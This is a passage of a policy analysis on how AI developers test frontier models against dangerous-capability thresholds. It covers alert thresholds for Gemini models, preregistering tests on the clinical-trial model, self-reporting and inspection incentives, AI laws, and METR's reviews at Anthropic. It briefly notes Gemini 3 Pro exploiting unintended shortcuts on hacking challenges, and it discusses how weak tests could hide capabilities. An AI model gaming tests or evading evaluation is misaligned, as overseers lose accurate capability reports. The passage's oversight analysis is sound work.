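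The October 2024 version dropped this fixed margin and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Staff made informal forecasts of how far elicitation would improve and how the model would score in the next round of testing. They also left headroom in case someone stole the model or a customer trained it further. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the next increase in training to less than fourfold.

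The policy still covered growth and the elicitation gap, but in words rather than numbers. The wording was more flexible and perhaps reflected more honestly what anyone knew, but it was harder to check because "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 30% chance.

The same policy contained an alert with lighter consequences. A model would reach this checkpoint on the way to automated research when it could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Anthropic would then test for the full threshold, report on progress, and aim to have level 3 security in place or nearly so, but it would not have to pause.

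Anthropic's current policy has no numerical buffer, but it allows for growth by letting the company count expected acceleration towards the automated-research threshold. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to create earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it had not done so by version 3.4.

### The Gemini models that set off alerts

Google DeepMind has used alerts for several generations of Gemini models. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if one model stays below the alert, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. When a model does pass the alert, the current framework requires the company to assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and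 the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert.

The table shows five models that set off at least one alert. The weapons column covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Weapons alert | Hacking alert | Finding on the critical levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not reached | Reached | Below |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Reached | Reached | At first could not rule out the weapons level, later below |
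| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Not reached, under a revised framework | Reached | Below |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Not reached | Reached | Below |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Reached | Reached | Below |

Gemini 3 Pro's hacking results show how the second stage works. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the company's main hacking test, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, but experts cautiously counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. The company then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. It completed none, and the company judged it below the critical level.

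Gemini 3.7 Flash came closer to the critical level on weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that some expert testers got accurate, usable information on every stage of both scenarios they tried. The company still put the model below the critical level, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. The need for steering is a good reason, since the critical level concerns people with low to medium resources. The average score is a weaker reason, because a single successful attacker is enough to cause the harm.

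### Why an alert is easier to admit

A developer that reports an alert admits only that its AI model may be getting close to the trigger. It has to test more, which costs about 5 in the payoff model, but it can start on the safeguards while its AI model is still below the trigger. Having safeguards ready also lowers the cost of later finding that the AI model has reached the trigger, because the developer loses fewer customers to a delay.

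Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework goes further than alert thresholds with its tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones and carry safeguards in proportion to the smaller risk. Unlike an alert, which is only a warning, a tracked level triggers its own, lighter obligations. French firms clustered at 49 employees because several duties began at 50. If a developer's obligations increase in small steps instead, it has less to gain by staying just under any one of them.

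Early warning helps little when no affordable safeguard exists, as with protection against the best-funded state hackers. A developer that expects an alert to lead to an expensive trigger still has some reason to avoid the alert.

The Gemini record fits this account, because the company reported repeated alerts and no crossings. But the record would look the same if the models really were below the critical levels.

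### How a buffer can fail

Developers usually choose the size of their own safety buffers, and outsiders can't easily tell a small buffer from a large one. For its automated research alert, for example, Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take people several hours. In November 2025 the company argued that these tasks cover only a narrow part of research, so a model that scored low on them was unlikely to speed up AI progress much. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 times the score of the human reference solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 times. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The company still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the alert threshold. That may be right for such a narrow test, but 1.27 is hard to call a low score, and readers of the model card can't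 tell how much higher the threshold is.

A buffer can also become too small if progress speeds up. At 1.9 times the old pace, which METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, the 4 points of growth in the worked example become 7.6, and the alert threshold should drop to 26.2. The developer could instead test about twice as often. Google DeepMind's framework allows for either response but doesn't say how much faster progress must be before the company acts.

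After an alert goes off, the developer can reinterpret it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons in 2025. Google DeepMind then revised its framework to measure expected real-world harm more directly. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised threshold, although it beat Deep Think on one set of biology questions and roughly matched it on another. The company's argument was reasonable, since a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily cause harm. The company also kept its safeguards in place, so it gained little from the change. The same revision would look much more suspicious if the safeguards were more burdensome.

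METR's template for developers would make such changes easier to see. It asks a developer to publish both the scores below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the dangerous level and the scores it would expect from a model that had. Outsiders could then measure the buffer, and a public log would record any change to it. The template also requires a third party to approve the developer's case that the next round of training will not take a model past a threshold for which safeguards aren't ready.

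An alert can become a formality too. Every model in the table set off the hacking alert, and each time the company concluded that the model was below the critical level. The alert did lead to extra tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash came with updated safeguards, so the company was not ignoring it. But an alert that goes off for every new model no longer helps identify which one is closest to the trigger. That has to come from the follow-up tests and the people who interpret them.

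### Tests that can no longer give a warning

A test gives warning only while its scores can still rise. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest hacking challenges, so even a far stronger model could solve only one more. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned the 13 harder challenges in advance. It also retired its other hacking tests because they added little to the main one. Scores on Anthropic's research tests had also reached their ceiling by February 2026, which is partly why the company relied so heavily on its staff survey.

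A new test can start out too hard to be informative. If the 13 challenges are a fair sample of attacks of that kind, a model that could complete one in five such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of completing none of the 13. A model that fails at the last stage of every attack gets the same score of zero as one that fails at the first. A model that scores 11 out of 12 on the old test and 0 out of 13 on the new one could improve a good deal before either score changed much. Reporting how many stages of each attack a model completed would show some of that improvement, and so would adding challenges of intermediate difficulty.

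METR notes that the European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to define at least one measurable level of risk that their model has not reached. A company still needs a test on which a model's score rises as it approaches that level, and such tests are getting harder to build for the most capable models.

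## Registering tests in advance: the clinical trial model

An alert threshold constrains a developer only if the developer sticks to the score it chose before testing. Medical researchers hold one another to such choices through preregistration. Before the results are known, they record the test plan and decision rule in a place where nobody can change them unnoticed.

### What registries were for

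When a drug trial failed, its sponsor could leave the result unpublished, so doctors saw mainly the successes. Researchers could also switch outcomes. A heart trial may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other things, and a researcher who has seen the data can present whichever improved as the trial's main outcome. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one outcome, then in a trial that records 14 unrelated outcomes, it has a chance of 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30%, of looking beneficial on at least one.

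A registry makes both practices visible. Researchers enter a trial's purpose, its design, who can take part, and its outcomes in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry that opened in 2000. The primary outcome is the one used to judge whether the treatment worked. Entries are public and older versions stay on file, so readers can compare the published article with the plan as it stood before the trial began. They can also see when a finished trial has no results.

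American law requires registration only for some trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies listed by July 2024 fell outside the law, including the earliest safety trials of new drugs. Sponsors of covered trials must post their results within 12 months of collecting the final data on the primary outcome. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the Food and Drug Administration could not fine sponsors for noncompliance until a rule change in 2016. Many leading journals had refused since the early 2000s to publish trials that were not registered in advance.

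### Did registration work?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

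Other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons for newer drugs as an explanation, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add. The institute was also more closely involved in the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, and their data could not support one, because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Of the 25 registered trials, 18 received their first funding before the registry opened, so many must have registered when they were already under way.

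Better evidence from the same study is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

Registration didn't end outcome switching. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the change was disclosed in the article. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that were not labeled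 as new.

Checks on larger samples look mainly at primary outcomes and find fewer problems, though still many. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 130 of 389 trials (33%) had changed at least one. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 such studies, and the typical one found changes in 31% of trials. More recently, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* checked trials in journals on digestive and liver disease and found major discrepancies in 27%. Some of these changes are harmless, and the most common one in the last study was measuring the outcome at a different time.

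Trial results also often appear late or not at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 64% were registered before they started. Results of some kind had appeared for 58% within two years and 81% within five.

A registry makes it possible to detect when a company departs from its registered plan, but only if someone checks. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to check each clinical trial, and there are hundreds of thousands of trials. Only a few companies test models near capability triggers, so a small team could check all their registered tests.

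### Proposals for AI tests

The UK's AISI adopted a form of preregistration to save time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that AISI often gets access to a model shortly before release, so it designs its tests and drafts its report beforehand. The plan covers the tasks, baselines, scoring and general approach to elicitation. It leaves out the final prompts and settings, which testers have to tune to each model. AISI's directors and outside advisers review the plan, but the post does not mention a public registry. As a long-term goal, AISI also wants to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold.

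Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a fuller procedure. Testers work through six phases and register after the third, when they have settled their goals, methods, analysis and schedule but not yet collected data. They file the plan in a time-stamped repository, which can be public or open only to trusted reviewers. At the end they file a report that explains every departure from the plan. The procedure has had little real use. Of its six worked examples, five are existing studies rewritten to fit the template and one is invented.

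*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Under the guidance, outside testers should define what they are measuring before they start. If they adjust the test as they go, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover decision rules.

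Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such adjustments can matter. The paper examines experiments that treat AI models like human volunteers. One tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro ran it in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the instructions and the treatment of odd answers, among other things. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported any one of these results with an accurate description of the method.

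Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that it matters more for cheap experiments, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. The same is true of many capability tests, although expensive ones, such as laboratory trials with volunteers, are more like clinical trials.

None of these proposals comes from a developer registering a test of its own capability trigger.

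### A sponsor that wants a negative result

Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, since both want to present their products in a positive light. Developers want high coding scores for a launch announcement, but they have an incentive to score low on tests for a capability trigger, because they avoid the obligation if the dangerous ability does not show up.

Medical registries mainly guard against false successes, which a sponsor can get by trying many outcomes and reporting the best. A developer that wants to avoid tripping a capability trigger could do the reverse, running several versions of a test and reporting only the lowest score. This has the same effect as a rule that a model must pass every version to trip the trigger. Registration would prevent this if the developer had to list every version and report all the results.

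But a developer doesn't need to run several versions of a test if the first is weak. It can register a single attempt with a small token budget, follow the plan exactly, and honestly report a low score. A drug company gains much less from a weak trial, since a small or careless one will often miss the benefit the company hopes to show.

The closest medical parallel is the non-inferiority trial, in which a sponsor tries to show that a treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Sloppy measurement helps the sponsor, because it tends to make two treatments look alike. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials. Of the 17 designed to show non-inferiority, 15 succeeded, while only 33 of all 120 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The non-inferiority trials were not necessarily lax, since many of those treatments may truly have been equivalent,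 but the results do show that a finding of "no important difference" is easier to get than a finding of benefit. A developer near a trigger also wants to find no important difference.

A registered capability test has to set both the amount of effort and the analysis in advance, and it has to count weak evidence against the developer.

### What a registered capability test would contain

The table shows an invented entry for a hacking trigger. It combines fields from the proposals above with others that are needed because the incentive is reversed.

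| Field | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final model, with its refusals removed, identified by a code computed from its weights | Testing a weaker version |
| Tasks | 100 simulated attacks, listed in a sealed file | Dropping or adding tasks after seeing scores |
| Elicitation budget | Fine-tuning on similar tasks, six engineer-weeks on tools, and five attempts per task at 50 million tokens each | Testing with little effort |
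| Check on the set-up | The same methods must first match the best score outsiders have got from an older model | Poor elicitation that looks thorough on paper |
| Baseline | Skilled people's results on the same tasks, filed before the model's | Choosing a flattering comparison later |
| Scoring | A task is solved if any attempt succeeds; testers repeat runs that crash | Discarding inconvenient successes |
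| Decision rule | Below the trigger only if the model solves 13 tasks or fewer | Reinterpreting a close result |
| Decision-maker | A named officer, who signs the finding within ten days and explains any departure from the plan | Blurring who was responsible |
| Earlier runs | Every previous test of this model or its unfinished versions, with scores | Registering only after a good result |

The limit of 13 follows from treating a model as dangerous if it can solve 20% of such tasks. A model with exactly that ability would solve 20 out of 100 on average, but about 5% of the time it would solve 13 or fewer by chance. The developer can therefore claim to be below the trigger if its model solves 13, but must apply the safeguards if it solves 14, even though 14% is less than 20%. The limit would fall to five if the developer registered only 50 tasks, and to zero if it registered 20. A smaller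 test makes the developer's claim harder to support, so the developer has a reason to test more.

More tasks do not make up for poor elicitation, so the check on the set-up matters most. Anthropic scored well below METR on AI research tasks, even though it tested a newer model. If such a check had been in force, the company would have had to run METR's version or improve its own methods before relying on its result.

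The rule also has to specify what follows from the result. Before testing Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic could have registered which evidence would outweigh a research test that failed to rule the threshold out, and how it would treat unclear survey answers. With a registered rule, METR would have known, when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which score would have counted as High.

Naming a decision-maker is the least controversial part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already recommends that developers make clear who is accountable for decisions based on test results, and that they keep some separation between the staff who test models and those who develop them.

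### Secret test content

A developer cannot publish a test on making biological weapons, because the questions could help someone build one. Even harmless questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data.

Hashes solve part of this problem. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the contents from the code. A developer could publish the hash before testing and show the file to a cleared reviewer afterwards. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used hashes to lock the predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and judging scripts for its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Software recomputed the hashes whenever anyone changed the project. If the researchers found a mistake after running the tests, they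 left the original file in place.

A hash shows only that a file has not changed. A developer could hash ten different plans and later reveal only the one that suits it, so an outside registry would have to hold the complete list with dates. Someone trustworthy would also have to read the plan before testing, because a hash does not show whether the test is weak.

### Unregistered pilot runs

Testers need trial runs to find out whether a test works, but a developer could spend an afternoon running different versions until it found one that the model fails, and then register that version. Some medical researchers also register too late. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 92 of 559 published trials (16%) had registered only after the study was complete.

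Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many versions they had tried and on which models. A researcher could still lie, but the false statement would be on record, and colleagues or computer logs could expose it.

Another solution is to register a test before the model exists. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, then registered it on 25 March 2026 with rules for which future models would qualify. They ran it on six models released later. The first, Grok 4.20, was the main test, and they used the other five to check whether the result held up.

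Developers release models every few months, so they could register the test plan for the next one before its training begins. Unlike outside researchers, they would still see unfinished versions during training and could adjust the final version or its test based on what they saw. Reporting the scores of those unfinished versions would reveal a sudden drop in scores at the end.

### Capabilities that outrun the plan

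A test plan registered in advance may become useless within months if the model solves every task or someone discovers a much better way to elicit its abilities. Vaccaro handles the changes that can be foreseen with rules for later stages. For example, if a model gets more than 90% right, testers move on to a harder set they have already prepared.

The developer needs permission to depart from the plan when something unforeseen happens. Because AI developers have an incentive to get low scores, whereas drug companies want positive results, testers could try any unplanned method that might raise the score but would need an outside reviewer's agreement for a change that lowers it. Some of those changes would deserve approval, such as OpenAI's correction of its inflated protocol test for gpt-oss.

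Registering a test plan also does not stop a company from rewriting the trigger itself, though the registry entry could at least record which version of the framework was in force.

### Nobody to refuse an unregistered result

Medical researchers register trials largely because journals and regulators can reject their work. Without that pressure, they often ignore the rules. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials that were overdue to post results in October 2020, and American law applied to only four of them. Journals also enforce the rules unreliably. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of 58 misreported trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both were listed as endorsing the reporting standard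 that the articles had broken.

AI developers publish test results in their own system cards, so no editor can reject them. Professional standards are beginning to appear. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the Evals-Consensus project published guidance in 2026 on building tests and reporting their results, along with a public statement of support. Signing the statement does not give anyone the power to reject a bad test.

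Under a rule-out standard, a regulator could refuse to accept a low score as evidence that a capability is absent unless the developer had registered the test before running it, in a plan that called for enough effort. Without that evidence, the developer would have to apply the safeguards, so skipping registration would have the same consequence as tripping the trigger. The regulator would need staff who can tell a demanding plan from a weak one. In California it would probably also need a new law, since the current one lets developers choose their own thresholds.

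## Self-reporting, inspection and independent testers

A regulator can reject a weak test only if it knows the test was weak, which it can learn from the developer's own report, inspectors, outside testers or an employee who speaks up. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1990s with polluting factories in mind. The theory applies fairly well to AI because a factory that measures its own waste faces much the same choice as a developer that tests its own model.

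### Why a smaller penalty can bring in more reports

Suppose inspectors catch one offending company in ten and fine it 1,000. Hiding an offence then costs a company 100 on average. If the regulator charges only 99 to any company that confesses, an offender does slightly better by confessing. The expected cost of offending barely changes, so almost no additional companies offend. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes two gains from such a scheme. The authorities don't have to search for offenders who report themselves, and those offenders pay a known amount instead of risking a large fine.

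In a 1993 paper on factories whose pollution varies by chance, the economist Arun Malik found that when firms report themselves, the regulator can audit less often but has to punish more often. Self-reporting may therefore not be worth it if imposing penalties is expensive.

A developer that admits crossing an AI trigger must meet the triggered obligation as well as pay any fine. In the payoff model, a developer that hides a known crossing loses 200 on average, half from the penalty and half from its own expected losses. If it admits the crossing, it pays a reduced penalty plus the cost of the safeguards. It will do so only if the total is less than 200, so the reduced penalty must be below 110 when the safeguards cost 90 and below 50 when they cost 150. If the safeguards cost more than 200, the developer won't admit the crossing even if the penalty is waived entirely.

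### Penalties that reward not looking

Reduced penalties for self-reporting can only influence a company that knows it has something to report. Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that a company has good reason to learn about its risks if it must pay for any harm it causes. If it pays only when it was careless given what it knew, it may prefer to know less, unless the court also asks whether it should have found out. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico argued similarly in 2000 that firms do too few environmental audits of themselves because they fear that regulators will use the findings against them.

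Suppose the safeguards in the payoff model cost 90, which is low enough that a developer would rather comply than hide a crossing it knew about. The table shows how much the rule changes the developer's gain from testing, before subtracting the test's cost of 5.

| What the regulator punishes | Gain from testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|
| Only hiding a known crossing | 2.4 | No |
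| Any crossing without safeguards, whatever the developer knew | 26.4 | Yes |
| Any crossing without safeguards, unless the developer tested properly | 32.4 | Yes |

Under the first rule, a developer that never looked for a crossing pays no penalty, so multiplying the penalty by ten would not give it more reason to test. Finding a crossing saves it only 10, the difference between its own expected loss of 100 and the safeguards' cost of 90. The test finds a crossing 24% of the time, so testing saves it 2.4 on average.

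Under the second rule, finding a crossing saves 110, and 24% of that is 26.4. The third rule adds 6, because the developer no longer risks a penalty when a good test misses a crossing. If the safeguards cost 400, the developer skips the test under the first two rules. Under the third, the exemption is worth 6 and the test costs 5, so testing is barely worthwhile, and the developer would hide any crossing it found.

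Pfaff and Sanchirico favoured the third kind of rule, which ties the fine to how hard the firm looked for violations. Because regulators can seldom see that effort, the two suggested using clues such as how the violation came to light and whether the firm disclosed and fixed it. An AI developer's effort should be easier to see than a factory's, since testing leaves records such as transcripts, token budgets and staff hours. If the developer registered a test plan in advance, the regulator could compare those records with it.

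### Inspection games

Economists use inspection games to study how inspectors and the parties they inspect respond to incentives. In the payoff model, a weak test saved the developer 36 when safeguards cost 400 and the judge accepted the result. If inspectors can impose a fine of 360 when they discover a weak test, the developer gains from running one only if inspectors check fewer than one test in ten.

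Suppose also that an inspection costs 2 and that exposing a weak test is worth 40 to the public. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of tests are weak. If inspectors always checked, the developer would test properly and the inspectors would have no reason to check. If they never checked, the developer would always run weak tests. In equilibrium, inspectors check 10% of tests and 5% of tests are weak.

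Doubling the fine halves the number of inspections and leaves 5% of tests weak. Halving the cost of an inspection cuts the share of weak tests to 2.5%. In this game, giving inspectors easier access therefore reduces weak testing more than raising fines does.

The result assumes that inspectors decide each time whether to check a test. If a law required them to check slightly more than 10% of tests, regardless of what they expected to find, the developer would never gain from skimping. There are so few leading AI developers that inspectors could check every important test.

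### Self-reporting under American environmental law

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA has for decades reduced or waived punitive fines when a company promptly finds, discloses and corrects its own violations.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper examined whether companies deserved this trust. It found that, on average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but it found evidence of this improvement only among facilities with clean records.

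The violations that companies disclosed also tended to be minor, involving paperwork more often and emissions less often than the violations the EPA found itself. Researchers disagree about whether inspections make companies more likely to report their own violations. According to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*, the EPA's inspector general concluded in 2022 that the agency lacked adequate controls to make sure its screening of self-reports worked.

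A similar discount for AI developers would probably lead them to admit late reports and missed deadlines before they admitted hiding that a model had crossed a capability threshold. A regulator would also take a risk by relaxing its scrutiny of a developer just because the developer had confessed to a minor violation.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A regulator can require an outside auditor instead of relying on the company. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether it matters who chooses and pays that auditor. This design makes their study the best evidence available on the question.

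Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But some auditors charged as little as $200–300, less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so they were probably not taking all of them.

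The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for such an audit in two industrial regions, and half of them entered a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

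Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which cut the share to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

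Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the result may not carry over to other industries or countries. But the old system's failure is relevant to AI, because the auditors were qualified, had to use a required format and could lose their licences, and they still reported what their clients wanted.

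### What the AI laws require

Three sets of rules now cover how developers report on their own triggers: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
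| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Similar ban | Fines for giving the Commission wrong or misleading information |
| Changes to a framework | Publish within 30 days, with a justification | Similar | Log how and why, and send it to the EU's AI Office |
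| Elicitation | No standard | No standard | State-of-the-art methods that match what misusers could do |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Similar | Required, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | No special protection | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

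California's ban on false statements comes close to the first rule in the payoff model. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly doesn't know its model has passed a trigger isn't lying when it says the model is below it. The reasonableness requirement could still help, since a court might decide that relying on a careless test is unreasonable.

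The small size of the fine makes this worse. Suppose California fined every crossing without safeguards, whatever the developer knew, and always caught the offender. With a fine of $1 million and safeguards costing $90 million, the developer would gain 0.24 × (1 + 100 − 90), or $2.6 million, from a test that costs $5 million, so it would still skip the test. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but most of the pressure has to come from publicity, customers and lawsuits.

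European fines are large enough to matter. A company with annual sales of about $67 billion, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, could be fined about $2 billion. If the Commission had even a 5% chance of catching a violation, the expected penalty would be about $100 million, which matches the 100 used in the payoff model.

The EU is also the only one of the three that regulates how much effort companies put into testing. Companies that sign the code agree to use the best methods to elicit their models' abilities, to bring in qualified outside evaluators, and to keep giving outsiders free access to their most capable versions after launch. A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception is easier to abuse because the company makes the comparison. The Commission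 can also demand access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so, while California's law gives no state office that power.

The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote calls California's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. The public checks have been harder to set up than the self-reporting, and the report says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

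Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. In New York, the attorney general will share enforcement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That case began with visible harm to another company. No regulator appears to have penalised a developer yet for finding its own model below a trigger, and such a case would be much harder to prove.

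### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at a developer's judgment about a trigger was voluntary. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave them measurements from two stages of training, figures on computing power, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

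According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could check how Anthropic reasoned from the models' scores but not whether better elicitation would have raised them. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. An inspector with legal powers could have insisted on that check.

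The access still gave outsiders information they could not have got any other way. The private report contained the estimate of 1.97 behind the public phrase "less than a factor of 2", along with Anthropic's doubts. The company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but Brinsa quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

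Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

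Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, added that the details were commercially sensitive but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, citing an Associated Press story. The company's reason is plausible, since rivals would value a description of how a company doubled its pace. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details would let outsiders judge whether it had passed its threshold, a judgment that McCandlish and one other person make within the company.

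A government could settle this by reading the full version in confidence. California's law already requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents it covers for five years. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

### Changing terms of access

Anthropic's terms for METR differed from one project to the next, even within a few months.

| | Review of misalignment risk, published 20 October | Study of research acceleration, August–October | Embedded team, announced 15 October |
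|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and interviews; Anthropic could refuse requests | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information | No veto; can still require some redactions |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the key evidence | Not yet known |

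The first column comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers made small wording changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions. The new arrangement covers six METR employees, who have company hardware and desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

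Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Its conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

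Companies have some reason to limit what testers can take away. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a tester that holds several companies' secrets would be an attractive target.

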